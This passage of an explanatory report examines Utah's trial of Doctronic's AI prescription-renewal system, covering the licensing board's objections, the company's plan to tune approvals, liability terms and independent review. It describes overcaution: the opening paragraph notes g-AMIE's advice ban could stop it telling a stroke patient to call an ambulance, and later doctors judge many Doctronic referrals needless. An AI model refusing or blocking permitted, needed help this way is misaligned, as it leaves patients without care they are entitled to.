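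A tightly limited agent in high-stakes work needs a fast route to someone who can act outside its limits, because the harm from a needless block depends on what happens next. When Doctronic's system declines to renew a prescription, it passes the patient to a doctor, so a needless block may cause a delay of hours instead of weeks. g-AMIE's ban on advice could be more dangerous in an emergency because, taken literally, it would stop the system from telling a patient with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance.

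### Who decides what risk is acceptable

How risky an agent seems can depend on what it is compared with. Utah's AI office compares Doctronic with telehealth companies, pharmacists, and busy clinics where a covering doctor approves refills after a brief look. The licensing board compares it with a doctor who assesses the patient. In a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, the board warned that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Both comparisons describe real care, but many patients now get care closer to the office's examples when they should get care closer to the board's.

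The state made the decision before hearing much from the board. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the board's members learned of the trial from the news and that five AI specialists oversee it, none of them a doctor. In April, 11 of the board's 14 physicians signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. The state refused but later set up a joint working group with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 doctors and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

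Some of the decision also rests with the company. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, in response to the cases doctors had called overly cautious. That would reduce the needless referrals (87 per 1,000 cases) and probably increase the renewals that satisfied neither doctor (22 per 1,000). When the company adjusts the software, it will be deciding how many doubtful renewals to accept for each avoided referral, a choice that affects patients' welfare, whether or not anybody outside the company discusses it. Federal regulators may also have a say, but Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

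A company will weigh the risk more carefully if it has to pay for the harm. According to Utah's memo, Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. At the end of August, the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers still described terms that capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but terms like these can make those remedies hard to use.

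No party here is well placed to set the threshold alone. Doctronic earns money from each renewal. Doctors understand the clinical dangers best, but they have an interest in keeping the work and do not meet the patients who never get an appointment. The AI office can weigh both kinds of harm, but it launched the trial and has a stake in its success. The most defensible arrangement would be for the regulator to set the threshold in public, clinicians to judge which errors are serious, and someone independent to count them.

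Utah has moved some way towards this. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's results, which until this autumn depended on the company's own doctors. In October the state signed agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other companies to test more tools (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The new trials include prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Outside evaluators will take part (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).
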